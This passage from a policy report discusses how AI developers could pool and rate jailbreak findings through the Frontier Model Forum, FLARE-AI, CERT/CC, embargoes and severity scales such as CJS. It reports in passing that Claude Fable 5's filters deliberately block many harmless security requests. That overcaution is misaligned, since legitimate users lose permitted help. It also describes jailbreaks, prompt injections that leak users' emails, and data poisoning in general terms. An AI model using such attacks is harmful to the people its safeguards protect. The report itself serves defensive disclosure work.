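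The FMF says its legal arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, but its director, Chris Meserole, still wants more certainty. He told a US House subcommittee on 4 June that sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allow (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Export controls limit the transfer of some technology to foreigners, which could matter for a pool with members or testers abroad. Meserole also asked what would happen to sensitive information that companies volunteer to government agencies, and when the public could obtain it.

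### Does the 2015 Act cover AI flaws?

Congress tried to remove similar legal fears in ordinary computer security with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information with the government or with one another. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists limits on liability for sharing, exemption from public records requests, and safeguards for legal privilege (the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential). The Act also contains an antitrust exemption, though not for price-fixing. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* notes that the Act creates no duty to share information or to act on information received. This partly answers the worry about negligence, though limiting a company's liability for sharing a report does not give it immunity for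 leaving the flaw unfixed.

Whether the Act's protections cover AI flaws depends on the type of flaw. The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator can describe a security vulnerability, which the Act defines as something that could help to defeat a security control. Security controls protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or the information in it.

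A hidden instruction that makes an AI agent leak its user's emails fits the Act's definition well, because the attack breaches confidentiality. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon fits badly, because the system keeps running, nobody steals private data, and the failed safeguard was meant to protect people outside the system. A lawyer could argue that the jailbreak compromises the system's integrity by making it do what its operator forbade, but this isn't settled law, and a general counsel might not want to rely on it. A statement that simply reports that a model has become good at designing pathogens fits even less well, because it doesn't describe a security flaw.

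Even the protection that clearly applies may not last. The Act was written to last ten years and expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since revived it with short extensions. One of these, in February 2026, applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports two lapses in about a year. Companies may keep sharing during a lapse, but they can't be sure that Congress will later protect what they shared.

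As of November 2026, the Act was due to expire again on 11 December. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations were backing a provision in the House's defence bill to extend the Act to 2035. Senator Rand Paul has been the main obstacle to a long extension. He insists on a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House bill would also add a definition of AI to the Act and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. A definition of AI alone would not bring jailbreaks under the Act, so developers that want certainty would need Congress to name flaws in AI safeguards.

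### What the Frontier Model Forum's members have shared

The FMF's agreement is the main test of whether competing AI developers will share despite all this. The FMF launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up trusted channels for information about AI risks. Before the agreement, it alerted researchers at the other firms to work that members had already published, including OpenAI's threat reports and several jailbreaks described by Anthropic, and organised briefings on it. These briefings carried little commercial risk because the material was public.

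All the members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from.
- Threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, including information about who might be behind them.
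- Capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

The agreement is narrow. It is meant for serious risks to national security and public safety, and only members could take part when it was signed. The second version of the game predicts roughly this. The members agreed to share information about the accidents most likely to hurt all of them, and left out much of what might merely lose one of them customers.

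In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts in biology and computer security, meaning requests that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. It planned a pilot with companies outside the Forum, starting with other developers of leading models.

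The May 2026 issue brief names the six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all tied to safety or security. For example, a member may use another member's jailbreak to improve its own defences or to generate training data that closes a known safety gap. Restrictions like these make sharing less risky, because the sender has some assurance that a rival won't use the information to build a better product. The brief doesn't explain how anyone would check that members follow the restrictions. It says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it describes none of them.

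In his June testimony, Meserole argued for strengthening existing channels rather than creating new ones. He wanted them to focus on meaningful and actionable information so that important warnings don't get lost in a growing volume of technical detail. As the FMF's director, he has an obvious interest in its channel, but he is probably right that an established group with signed legal terms can move faster than a new institution.

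None of this shows how well the agreement works. The FMF hasn't published how many findings members have exchanged, how long a finding takes to reach the others, or how many fixes followed. It hasn't said whether all six contribute or a few supply nearly everything. "Jailbreak repositories" could mean old attacks that members lose nothing by sharing, or new ones that still work on rivals' models. The theory predicts far more of the old ones. Secrecy about the findings doesn't explain the lack of figures, because the FMF could publish totals and typical delays without revealing a single jailbreak.

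In one case, the organisers of the 2026 prompt-injection competition passed the 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 to Anthropic but not to its rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon all belong to the FMF, and the agreement's first category includes inputs crafted to manipulate a model. Anthropic therefore seems to have had a channel for forwarding the attacks, though whether it did so isn't public.

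The record is evidence against the bleakest prediction, that rivals left to themselves will share nothing. But it can't be used to tell whether the exchange is serious or token, and almost all of the evidence comes from the organisation that runs it. The planned pilot may be a better test. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was so cheap to jailbreak, isn't among the six members, and companies in its position might have the least to offer in return.

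### Exchanges between pairs of developers

Developers also share findings directly with one another. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other and used its own in-house tests. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own Claude models to help with misuse. OpenAI found the Claude models weaker than its o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. These models are now out of date, but the exercise showed that two close competitors would let each other look for flaws and publish unflattering results.

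With a swap like this, each company can see whether the other has delivered its report. This avoids the monitoring problem in the repeated game, where a company cannot see a finding that its rival has kept back. A rival also has a strong incentive to look hard for flaws. But the arrangement scales badly, since six developers that all tested one another would need 15 agreements and 30 sets of tests. Companies outside a pair would also learn only what the two chose to publish.

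News reports in 2026 also said that competing developers had begun to share information about attempts to copy their models through adversarial distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger one's outputs without its owner's permission. Meserole told Congress that this transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that when someone releases the copy openly, criminals can use it with nothing to stop them.

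Developers have a stronger incentive to share findings about adversarial distillation than about jailbreaks. Whoever copies one American developer's model becomes a stronger competitor to all of them, so a warning that helps a rival also protects the sender's own business. The antitrust risk may be greater, however, because coordinating against a common competitor is closer to what antitrust law is meant to prevent than swapping jailbreaks is. In a footnote to his request for guidance, Meserole singled out adversarial distillation as the subject on which more clarity would be especially valuable.

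## How would a finding travel through the pool?

Nobody has yet built a complete clearing house for AI flaws, so a made-up example will show what one would have to do. Five developers, A to E, belong to a pool. A tester finds a jailbreak that gets A's model to give detailed help with breaking into computer networks. It also works on B's and D's models, though she doesn't know that. The table shows how her report would move through the pool, with invented dates that assume everyone responds promptly.

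| Day | Step | Who sees what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intake | The clearing house receives the full attack. No developer sees anything. |
| 0 | Identity check | One member of staff sees the tester's name. The analysts see only a case number. |
| 1 | Reproduction | Two analysts see the attack and the harmful output from A's model. |
| 1 | Test for novelty | A sees a short description and says whether it knows of the flaw and has fixed it. |
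| 2 | Check on other models | The analysts see how often the attack works on each of the five models. |
| 3 | Notice | A, B and D each see the attack and the success rate on their own model. C and E see a general description. |
| 3–30 | Embargo | The tester knows that her finding is valid and when she may write about it. The public sees nothing. |
| 4–10 | Fix | A, B and D see any advice or training data that the others offer. |
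| 11 | Retest | The analysts see the new success rates. Each affected developer sees its own. |
| 30 | Publication | The public sees a general description and how long each developer took. The full attack stays confidential. |

Alongside these steps, the clearing house would rate how serious the finding is and arrange the tester's reward.

### From the report to the notice

The tester has to specify what she attacked. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the tester accessed it and where she was, since local laws differ. Claude, for example, has several versions and modes, and is available on Anthropic's website and in other companies' products. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box, so A's engineers could easily spend the first day testing the wrong version.

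Proposals differ on whether to check submitters' identities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would put every submitter through a "know-your-customer" check, as banks do. FLARE-AI accepts anonymous reports, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* lets people use a pseudonym. A clearing house can verify an anonymous report by running the attack itself, but it needs to know who sent the report before it says much in reply. If anyone could submit a half-working jailbreak and learn which of five models it worked on, criminals could use the clearing house to test their attacks for free. One compromise would be to send anonymous reporters only an acknowledgement and give the results to testers who have verified their identity.

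The analysts run the attack 60 times on each model to reproduce the finding and check whether it works on other models. It succeeds 24 times on A's model, 9 times on B's, 3 times on D's, and never on C's or E's.

C and E may still be vulnerable after sixty failures, which rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only success rates above about 5 per cent. Even 300 failures would rule out only rates above about 1 per cent. An attacker who tried 100 times against a model with a 1 per cent rate would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

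A small change to the wording might also make the attack work on C or E. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), therefore recommends testing variants of an attack as well as the original.

An outsider can test many companies' models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, measured how often 52 models from 10 developers refused dangerous biology questions. Its paper, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, reports refusal rates from under 10 per cent to almost 100. But trying a live jailbreak is more awkward than asking test questions, because it usually breaks the developer's usage policy and may leave a copy of the attack in C's logs before anyone has decided that C should see it. Members would have to give the clearing house accounts on which it may attack their models, and agree on who can read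 the logs.

Novelty is hard to test because a flaw can be old to one developer and new to another. *ADVERSA* (2026) documents jailbreaks found on commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its author withheld the exact prompts and notified none of the developers before publication, on the grounds that the general techniques were already well known. That is a reasonable way to avoid pointless reports, but FAR.AI's leaderboard showed that some well-known techniques still worked on some leading models. The clearing house should therefore ask each affected developer whether it has fixed the flaw, rather than close the case because somebody has seen the technique before.

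The pool also needs a way to spot duplicates. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different prompts could flood a system, and suggested software that compares reports by meaning instead of exact wording.

A, B and D should get the notice at the same time. If A heard first and blocked the attack, anyone already using it would notice and could move to B or D.

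*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes flaws in systems that let AI agents buy things. The researchers sent a joint notice like this to CoralOS, Fetch.AI and Google on 6 July 2026, with a 90-day embargo. When they posted the paper, Google had declined the reports under its reward programme and the other two had not yet responded. Prompt notice therefore doesn't guarantee a prompt reply. According to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*, its coordinators may step in when a flaw affects several vendors, or when a vendor stops replying, typically for about two weeks, which is a long time for a jailbreak to keep working on three public services.

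Deciding what to send C and E is harder. Sharing the full attack would help them look for variants, but it could then leak from two more places. A general description is probably the better default, with the full attack available if either developer finds signs of trouble.

### Fixing, retesting and publishing

A could quickly train a filter to recognise the attack, then spend longer training the model itself to resist it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearing house to help developers share such fixes, for example by securely hosting data for training filters. Anthropic called for something similar in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*. Sharing fixes would help D most, since its engineers see the attack work only once in 20 tries and would struggle to collect enough examples themselves.

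The analysts should retest with harmless requests, such as ordinary questions from network administrators, as well as new variants of the attack. They should keep the case open if a variant succeeds. CNAS points out that developers facing strong attacks often make their safeguards so cautious that they block legitimate users too, as Anthropic knowingly did with Claude Fable 5. If B stops all 60 attempts by refusing every question about networks, it fixes the jailbreak but makes its product worse, and will probably loosen the filter later.

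Several groups already distinguish between what can be published and what only a few people may see. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* puts research questions and high-level methods in a public tier, and detailed methods and fully specified threats in a tier for trusted networks. Key findings are normally public, except when even a one-sentence result would confirm a specific new threat.

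*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) divides its evidence in a similar way and adds a cryptographic commitment for the restricted part. A common way to make one is to compute a short code, called a hash, from the file. Changing a single letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same hash. If the clearing house gave each developer the hash on day 3, an auditor who later received the file could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had altered the evidence. The hash could also settle a dispute about who reported a flaw first, without anyone publishing the attack.

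### What FLARE-AI already does

FLARE-AI handles intake and notice, the two ends of this path, and leaves most of the work in between to whoever receives the report. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced its release on 1 July 2026.

The team based the design on its survey of 12 reporting systems. Only 3 let people report anonymously, while 9 offered some route to public disclosure. Eight had processes for coordinating with other organisations, including programmes run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the survey found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. The count of 8 covers organisations that have a process, and is weak evidence of how often they use it.

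Of the 49 experts the team consulted, nine worked for AI developers and three for bug bounty platforms. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. Reporters mostly wanted a short form, while recipients wanted as much detail as possible. Existing forms vary widely in length, which reflects the same disagreement.

FLARE-AI's answer is a form that changes with the reporter's answers. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

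- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve sexual material depicting children?

The tester in the example would answer no, yes and no, which should produce a vulnerability report. She would then see only the questions for that kind of report. Six fields are required, and she could fill in up to 30. Once she selected A's model, the form would show A's usage policies and suggest where to send the report.

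The finished report is machine-readable. FLARE-AI uses the model's name to add the model's developer and any relevant coordinators and databases to the list of recipients. The tester can change the list, or download the report and send it herself. Zhu and colleagues estimate that notifying a dozen organisations through existing forms could take a day or more.

But FLARE-AI builds the list from the information the tester enters. She tested only A's model, so the suggested developers would not include B and D unless she added them. The system makes it much easier to notify several companies that the tester knows are affected, but it doesn't identify the affected companies for her.

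CERT/CC could do that part. FLARE-AI sends reports to CERT/CC's online platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), among other channels. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC and a specialist AI security team review these reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, expects the link to let them look for the same flaw across platforms.

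According to CERT/CC's *Submitting a case*, anyone who sends a report to VINCE gets a tracking number, and the case stays "pending" while the coordinators ask any questions and decide whether to accept it. CERT/CC gives vendors the reporter's contact details unless she objects, and provides a separate box for private comments. It protects discussions with accounts and access controls because it considers encrypted email error-prone when many people are involved.

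CERT/CC can also give a flaw a CVE number, the standard label for a publicly known software vulnerability. These numbers may be less useful for chatbots. Longpre and colleagues note that users often can't see which version of an online service they have, and that an issue may be impossible to reproduce once the company has fixed it.

At launch, FLARE-AI's form, downloadable report and guide to 15 reporting systems worked, but delivery worked only in part. FLARE-AI sent reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and otherwise produced a list of suggested recipients. The university's announcement names only one working connection, VINCE. Neither announcement names a developer that receives reports directly, although staff from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped with the design.

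The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors CERT/CC's reporting service, has since scheduled a separate platform, VINCE-NT, to launch on 17 September 2026. After 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report must file it through VINCE-NT. A report that FLARE-AI sends to the older VINCE can still reach CERT/CC, but the tester may have to file again if she wants CISA to handle it.

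### How the other proposals differ

The Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and others proposed in 2025 would do more than FLARE-AI, which supplies the plan's standard report and routing but has no staff to decide how long a flaw should stay secret. Longpre and Appel want the centre to notify data suppliers, hosting services and app makers as well as developers, set the embargo for sensitive flaws, and help with requests for more time. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes it as a sort of public clearinghouse of known flaws and developers' efforts to deal with them. In April 2025 the team was discussing a pilot with partners.

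The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would take in reports all year round, grade them consistently, coordinate the fix and the disclosure, and then reward testers and publish statistics. Their plan is narrower than the 2025 one because it covers only jailbreaks, not every sort of AI flaw. But the organisation would have to make more judgements, and to notify relevant government bodies at the same time as developers.

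Notifying governments about findings could discourage developers from reporting their own near-misses. The Frontier Model Forum thinks near-misses generally belong in voluntary channels, separate from formal incident reporting. A clearing house could limit the problem by notifying governments only about findings above a certain severity.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave list CNAS, SecureBio, Guidelight and the FMF as organisations with overlapping proposals, though the overlap is only partial for at least CNAS and SecureBio.

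CNAS wants the US government to run the process. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, would receive reports, reproduce attacks, test them on other companies' models and assess the risk. Reports of a jailbreak led the Commerce Department in June 2026 to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model from public use. CNAS wrote its proposal after these events and published it while the severity of the jailbreak was still in dispute.

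The CNAS process would check other models more thoroughly than FLARE-AI, but its purpose is to help the government choose a response, from asking for a fix to cutting off public access. CNAS asks for information to be shared across the government but doesn't specifically address notifying every affected developer. Government agencies would also authorise publication, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave want testers to be free to describe their work in general terms when the embargo ends. In the example, a CNAS-style process would probably discover that B and D were affected, but the tester might wait much longer for permission to say so.

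SecureBio's main proposals deal with an earlier stage. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, it calls for better access to models for independent evaluators, for standard tests of biological capabilities, and for developers to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from unverified users. It doesn't propose a clearing house for jailbreaks, but its standard tests could help a clearing house compare models, and verifying users would mean fewer people could exploit a jailbreak during the embargo.

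An older plan, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), proposed a clearinghouse through which developers, US agencies and other companies would give early warning of dangerous abilities in new models. Nobody can patch an ability the way a developer patches a jailbreak, so much of the response has to come from people who defend hospitals or computer networks. A single organisation could handle both these warnings and the pool's findings, but it would need a separate list of recipients for each.

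### Why a 90-day embargo may fit badly

Ninety days is a common embargo in software. It gives a company time to write and test a patch and, ideally, users time to install it. For AI flaws, ninety days can be too long or too short.

A first fix for an online model should take far less than 90 days, because the developer can add a filter for all its users at once. Waiting is risky because someone else may find the flaw. In Herr and colleagues' data, most rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month. Governments may also demand faster action. SecureBio writes that the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5.

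But 90 days may be too short to repair the underlying weakness, which can survive into the next model. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. A 90-day embargo would have ended around July, when FAR.AI was already testing GPT-5.6 Sol. By then, whether the attack worked on the new model would have mattered more than whether OpenAI had fixed the old one. The clearing house should therefore retest the attack again when a developer releases a successor, and be able to extend the embargo on technical details if the attack still works. No embargo is long enough for open-weight models, because some people will keep using unpatched copies.

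A software embargo also puts pressure on the vendor, because the details will come out on a fixed date whether or not it has acted. A clearing house can't credibly threaten to publish a working jailbreak that helps people make weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose publishing how long fixes take for each model, which would be a safer way to apply pressure. It might also be a weaker one, since a developer may fear a bad statistic much less than a public exploit.

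Separate deadlines for separate tasks would probably work better than one long embargo. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act offers a partial precedent. Under duties that began on 11 September 2026, manufacturers must be able to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). These deadlines cover reports to the authorities, not public disclosure, but a pool could similarly require an acknowledgement within one day, a temporary block within a week and a general public description after 30 days. A developer that needed longer to retrain its model could keep the technique confidential for longer without hiding that the flaw existed.

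### Keeping the pool from becoming a danger

FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, since a collection of working jailbreaks would be an obvious target for criminals and foreign intelligence services. But without a record of past reports, an organisation can't easily recognise duplicates, repeat a test on a later model or notice that a developer has ignored several warnings. Reports can also still be stolen, because each recipient has its own copy. If the tester's report went to five developers, an attacker would only have to break into the least secure of them.

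Wide notice has a similar problem, because each added recipient could leak the attack. Suppose each recipient independently has a 0.2 per cent chance of doing so in any week. With *n* recipients and an embargo of *t* weeks, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.998ⁿᵗ. The table compares the three affected developers with a wider group of all five developers and three government bodies.

| Recipients of the full attack | Two-week embargo | 13-week embargo |
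|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 3.2% | 18.8% |

The 0.2 per cent is invented, but the comparison holds for any small rate. Eight recipients over two weeks are less likely to leak than three over 13 weeks, so a pool that fixes flaws quickly can tell more people without raising the risk of a leak. The risk continues after the embargo if recipients keep the file. They could delete the full attack after the retest and ask the clearing house for it when they need to test a new model, although protecting the central store would then matter more.

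The main safeguards all cause delays. Tiered access, which lets only named analysts and engineers open the full attack, reduces the number of people who could leak it. But if D's one approved engineer is on holiday, D's model stays vulnerable until someone approves another.

Sending a description instead of the attack is safer still, but the recipient then has to rebuild the attack from it. If the attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time, D's engineers could rebuild it perfectly, try it ten times and still have a 60 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time. They might then conclude that the report didn't apply to them.

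Sending only a fix, such as a trained filter, may not work for every firm, though it would be fastest if it did. A filter trained on attacks against A's model may miss the version that works on D's or block too many of D's ordinary users. Someone who obtained the filter could also probe it to learn what it was built to stop.

Redaction works well for the harmful output. D's engineers need the attack to build a defence, but they rarely need every step of the model's instructions. Whoever rates the finding needs to see every step, because the instructions can sound convincing but be useless. The clearing house could let one outside specialist read the full output and give everyone else a redacted copy. If finding that specialist took three days, the clearing house should send the notice first and settle the rating later.

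Some material is illegal to hold at all, so access rules can't solve the problem. If a tester reports that a model produces sexual images of children, FLARE-AI stops the report and directs her to the proper authorities. Only one of the 12 systems in the survey offered any guidance on such cases. Blocking the report protects the tester and the recipients, but the developer may then not learn of the flaw through FLARE-AI. Child safety organisations suggested to Longpre and colleagues that testers file two reports. One would send the evidence to an authorised body, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US. The other would contain no images, prompts or detailed description, and would record only that someone had flagged this risk in a particular model. The developer would then know which model to examine, but would have to find the cause without seeing the evidence.

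These precautions make little sense for an attack that is already on social media, because criminals have it and waiting would only delay the defenders. The clearing house should send such an attack to every affected developer immediately. To do so, it has to know that the attack is public, but of the forms in the survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or planned to.

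## Who decides how serious a finding is, and by what scale?

A clearing house needs a severity rating for each finding, based on how much harm it could enable and how easily, to decide which report to open first, how soon each developer must act and perhaps what to pay the tester. Members of a pool also need to use the same scale. Otherwise, one developer might rate an attack critical and block it overnight, while another rates it minor and leaves it for the next release.

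Developers have reason to rate flaws in their own models low, because a low rating can mean a smaller reward to pay, a later deadline for the fix and a better public record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers contest the severity of testers' findings and decide alone how quickly to fix them. Developers can rate a flaw too low without bad faith, since the people who built a safeguard know about the other layers behind it and tend to trust them. Testers have the opposite bias, because a high rating makes their work look more important.

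### What the software standard misses

Software firms mostly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which an international association of security teams maintains. The scorer answers questions about how an attacker reaches the flaw, such as whether the attack works over the internet and whether it needs a password. The scorer also rates how badly the flaw damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. A published formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and 9 or more counts as critical.

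Suppose a jailbreak makes an online chatbot explain how to build a weapon. Anyone with an internet connection can use it, so it gets the worst possible ratings on the CVSS questions about how easy a flaw is to exploit. The questions about damage fit jailbreaks as badly as the definitions in the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act do, because the harm falls on people outside the system. CVSS version 3.1, which is still widely used, gives 0 to any flaw that causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the scorer counts the model's disobedience as a loss of integrity, the jailbreak scores 5.3 when that loss is rated "low" and 7.5 when it is rated "high". The same jailbreak could therefore score 0, 5.3 or 7.5 depending on how the scorer interprets "integrity". A jailbreak that only made the chatbot write rude poems could get the same scores.

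Version 3.1 also has only two levels of attack difficulty, low and high. That is too coarse to describe an attack that works 40 per cent of the time on one model and 5 per cent on another.

CVSS works reasonably well for hijacked agents that leak private data, so a pool could keep it for those findings and use a different scale for jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a standard scale is most necessary for problems nobody will fully solve, because organisations have to choose which cases to deal with first.

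### The Claude Fable 5 case

There was no agreed way to rate the jailbreak that led to the US government's order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 as a restricted version of Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities. CNAS recounts that within days, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The Commerce Department then used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the model, including those inside the United States, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Mitchell reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) that the model was available worldwide again by 3 July.

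It isn't clear whether the government heard about the finding from Amazon, one of the other companies, or someone else. Amazon and Anthropic had a private channel under the FMF's sharing agreement, but CNAS's account leaves open whether anyone used it. Even if someone did, using it would not have settled how serious the jailbreak was.

Severity was hard to judge partly because Fable 5 blocks many harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four categories:

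- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are also part of the daily work of security professionals.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, help defenders more than attackers.
- Benign uses include fixing known bugs and analysing logs.

Fable 5's filters should block the first two categories. They also block much of the third and some of the fourth as a "safety margin", which Anthropic made wider than in its earlier models. Getting past the filters therefore doesn't prove someone obtained anything dangerous. If a jailbreak makes the model find software vulnerabilities, its severity depends on whether other widely available models could have found them too.

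Anthropic published these categories and a draft scale for rating jailbreaks when it redeployed the model. It said developers and governments needed consistent terms for discussing such risks. Anthropic also had a stake in the definitions, because a scale that gives no weight to abilities available elsewhere could make a jailbreak of its model look less serious. However, Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped with the draft, according to Resilient Cyber.

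### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic bases the level on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools already give the attacker as much |
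| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on many targets, tasks or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work and the user needs little skill with language models | Turning the technique into a working attack takes effort and skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

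A finding that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of its scores on the other axes. This keeps a jailbreak that is easy and well known but useless from being rated as dangerous. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model produces twenty supposed exploits and only an expert can tell which two work, the attacker still needs that expertise.

For other findings, the scorer adds up the scores on the four axes to get a provisional level, then can raise that level but never lower it. The scorer might raise it, for example, if a single output is alarming in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the weakness will take a long time to fix. A jailbreak may also become more serious when combined with other findings that developers haven't yet fixed.

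The rule against lowering the level applies only after the scoring, so a developer that wanted a low level could still choose low numbers for the axes. A disagreement over one point on one axis could move a finding into the next level, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, that one point would make the finding appear five times as serious, and one CJS-4 finding would be as serious as 25 at CJS-2.

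The discoverability axis could also create a bad incentive. A jailbreak can score zero on that axis if the tester keeps it secret, but gets the full score if she posts it online. That makes sense for deciding how fast to act, because a public attack needs an immediate response. But if the pool based rewards on the total score, it would pay less to testers who behaved well. The pool should leave discoverability out of any score that affects payment.

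### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the FMF released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is open for public comment until 21 December. It gives a jailbreak four ratings, each from 0 to 3, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes them as follows:

- Capability gain is the new or restricted ability that the jailbreak unlocks.
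- Capability scope is how broad or powerful that ability is.
- Ease of deployment is how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice.
- Ease of discovery is how easily others can find and reproduce the technique.

These closely match the four axes of Anthropic's draft, which isn't surprising, since Anthropic is a member of the Forum. The Forum's name on the framework still matters for a pool, because a rival might hesitate to adopt Anthropic's scale for flaws in its own models, while the Forum's other members can treat the framework as theirs.

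The framework covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A pool would also need to rate jailbreaks that help with biological and chemical weapons, and it could probably use the same four questions. The answers would be harder to check, though. An expert can run an exploit against a test computer to see whether it works, but nobody can responsibly make a pathogen to check a model's instructions.

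Kumari reports that Microsoft, another FMF member, says people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access or set off automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. The same jailbreak could be harmless in a chatbot that only answers questions and serious in an assistant that can read customer records and send payments. The FMF's ratings describe what an attacker could do with the technique, while Microsoft's test also depends on what the attacked system can access.

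A pool can use both a shared severity rating and each company's own. CVSS already separates a base score, which is the same for everyone, from each organisation's adjustments for its own systems. A clearing house could issue a base rating for a jailbreak, and a company that had connected the model to its payment system could treat the finding as more urgent. The company should not be able to use a local adjustment to avoid the pool's deadline.

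### Why the same jailbreak can change grade

Both frameworks measure capability gain against what attackers can already do, and that baseline moves as models and other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model to discover Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would add nothing and rate CJS-0.

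A moving baseline keeps old dangers from taking up everyone's time, but it could reward delay. Suppose B receives a report rated 3 for capability gain and does nothing for six months. Meanwhile, other companies release models that offer the same ability without a jailbreak. B can now truthfully say that the finding deserves a 0. The clearing house should therefore record two ratings, one for the day of the report and one for the present. It could use the first to judge B's conduct and the second to decide what to do next.

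The baseline causes another problem when a jailbreak works on several models. Developer A could say that its flaw adds little because an attacker can get the same help from developer B's jailbroken model, and B could say the same about A's. Both flaws would then get a low rating, even though the jailbreak might be exceptionally dangerous. To prevent this, the clearing house has to measure each flaw against the help that was available before anyone had the jailbreak.

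If a member's model really does give dangerous help to anyone who asks, attackers gain less capability from jailbreaking everyone else's models, because they can use the unguarded one instead. Low ratings for those jailbreaks would be accurate, but they would hide the real problem, which is the unguarded model. The clearing house should rate that model's failure to refuse as a separate finding, even though nobody needed a jailbreak to expose it.

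Ratings can go up as well. A technique that gets only textbook material from today's model may get much more from its successor. The clearing house should therefore re-rate an old attack whenever it retests that attack on a new model.

### A formula that counts models

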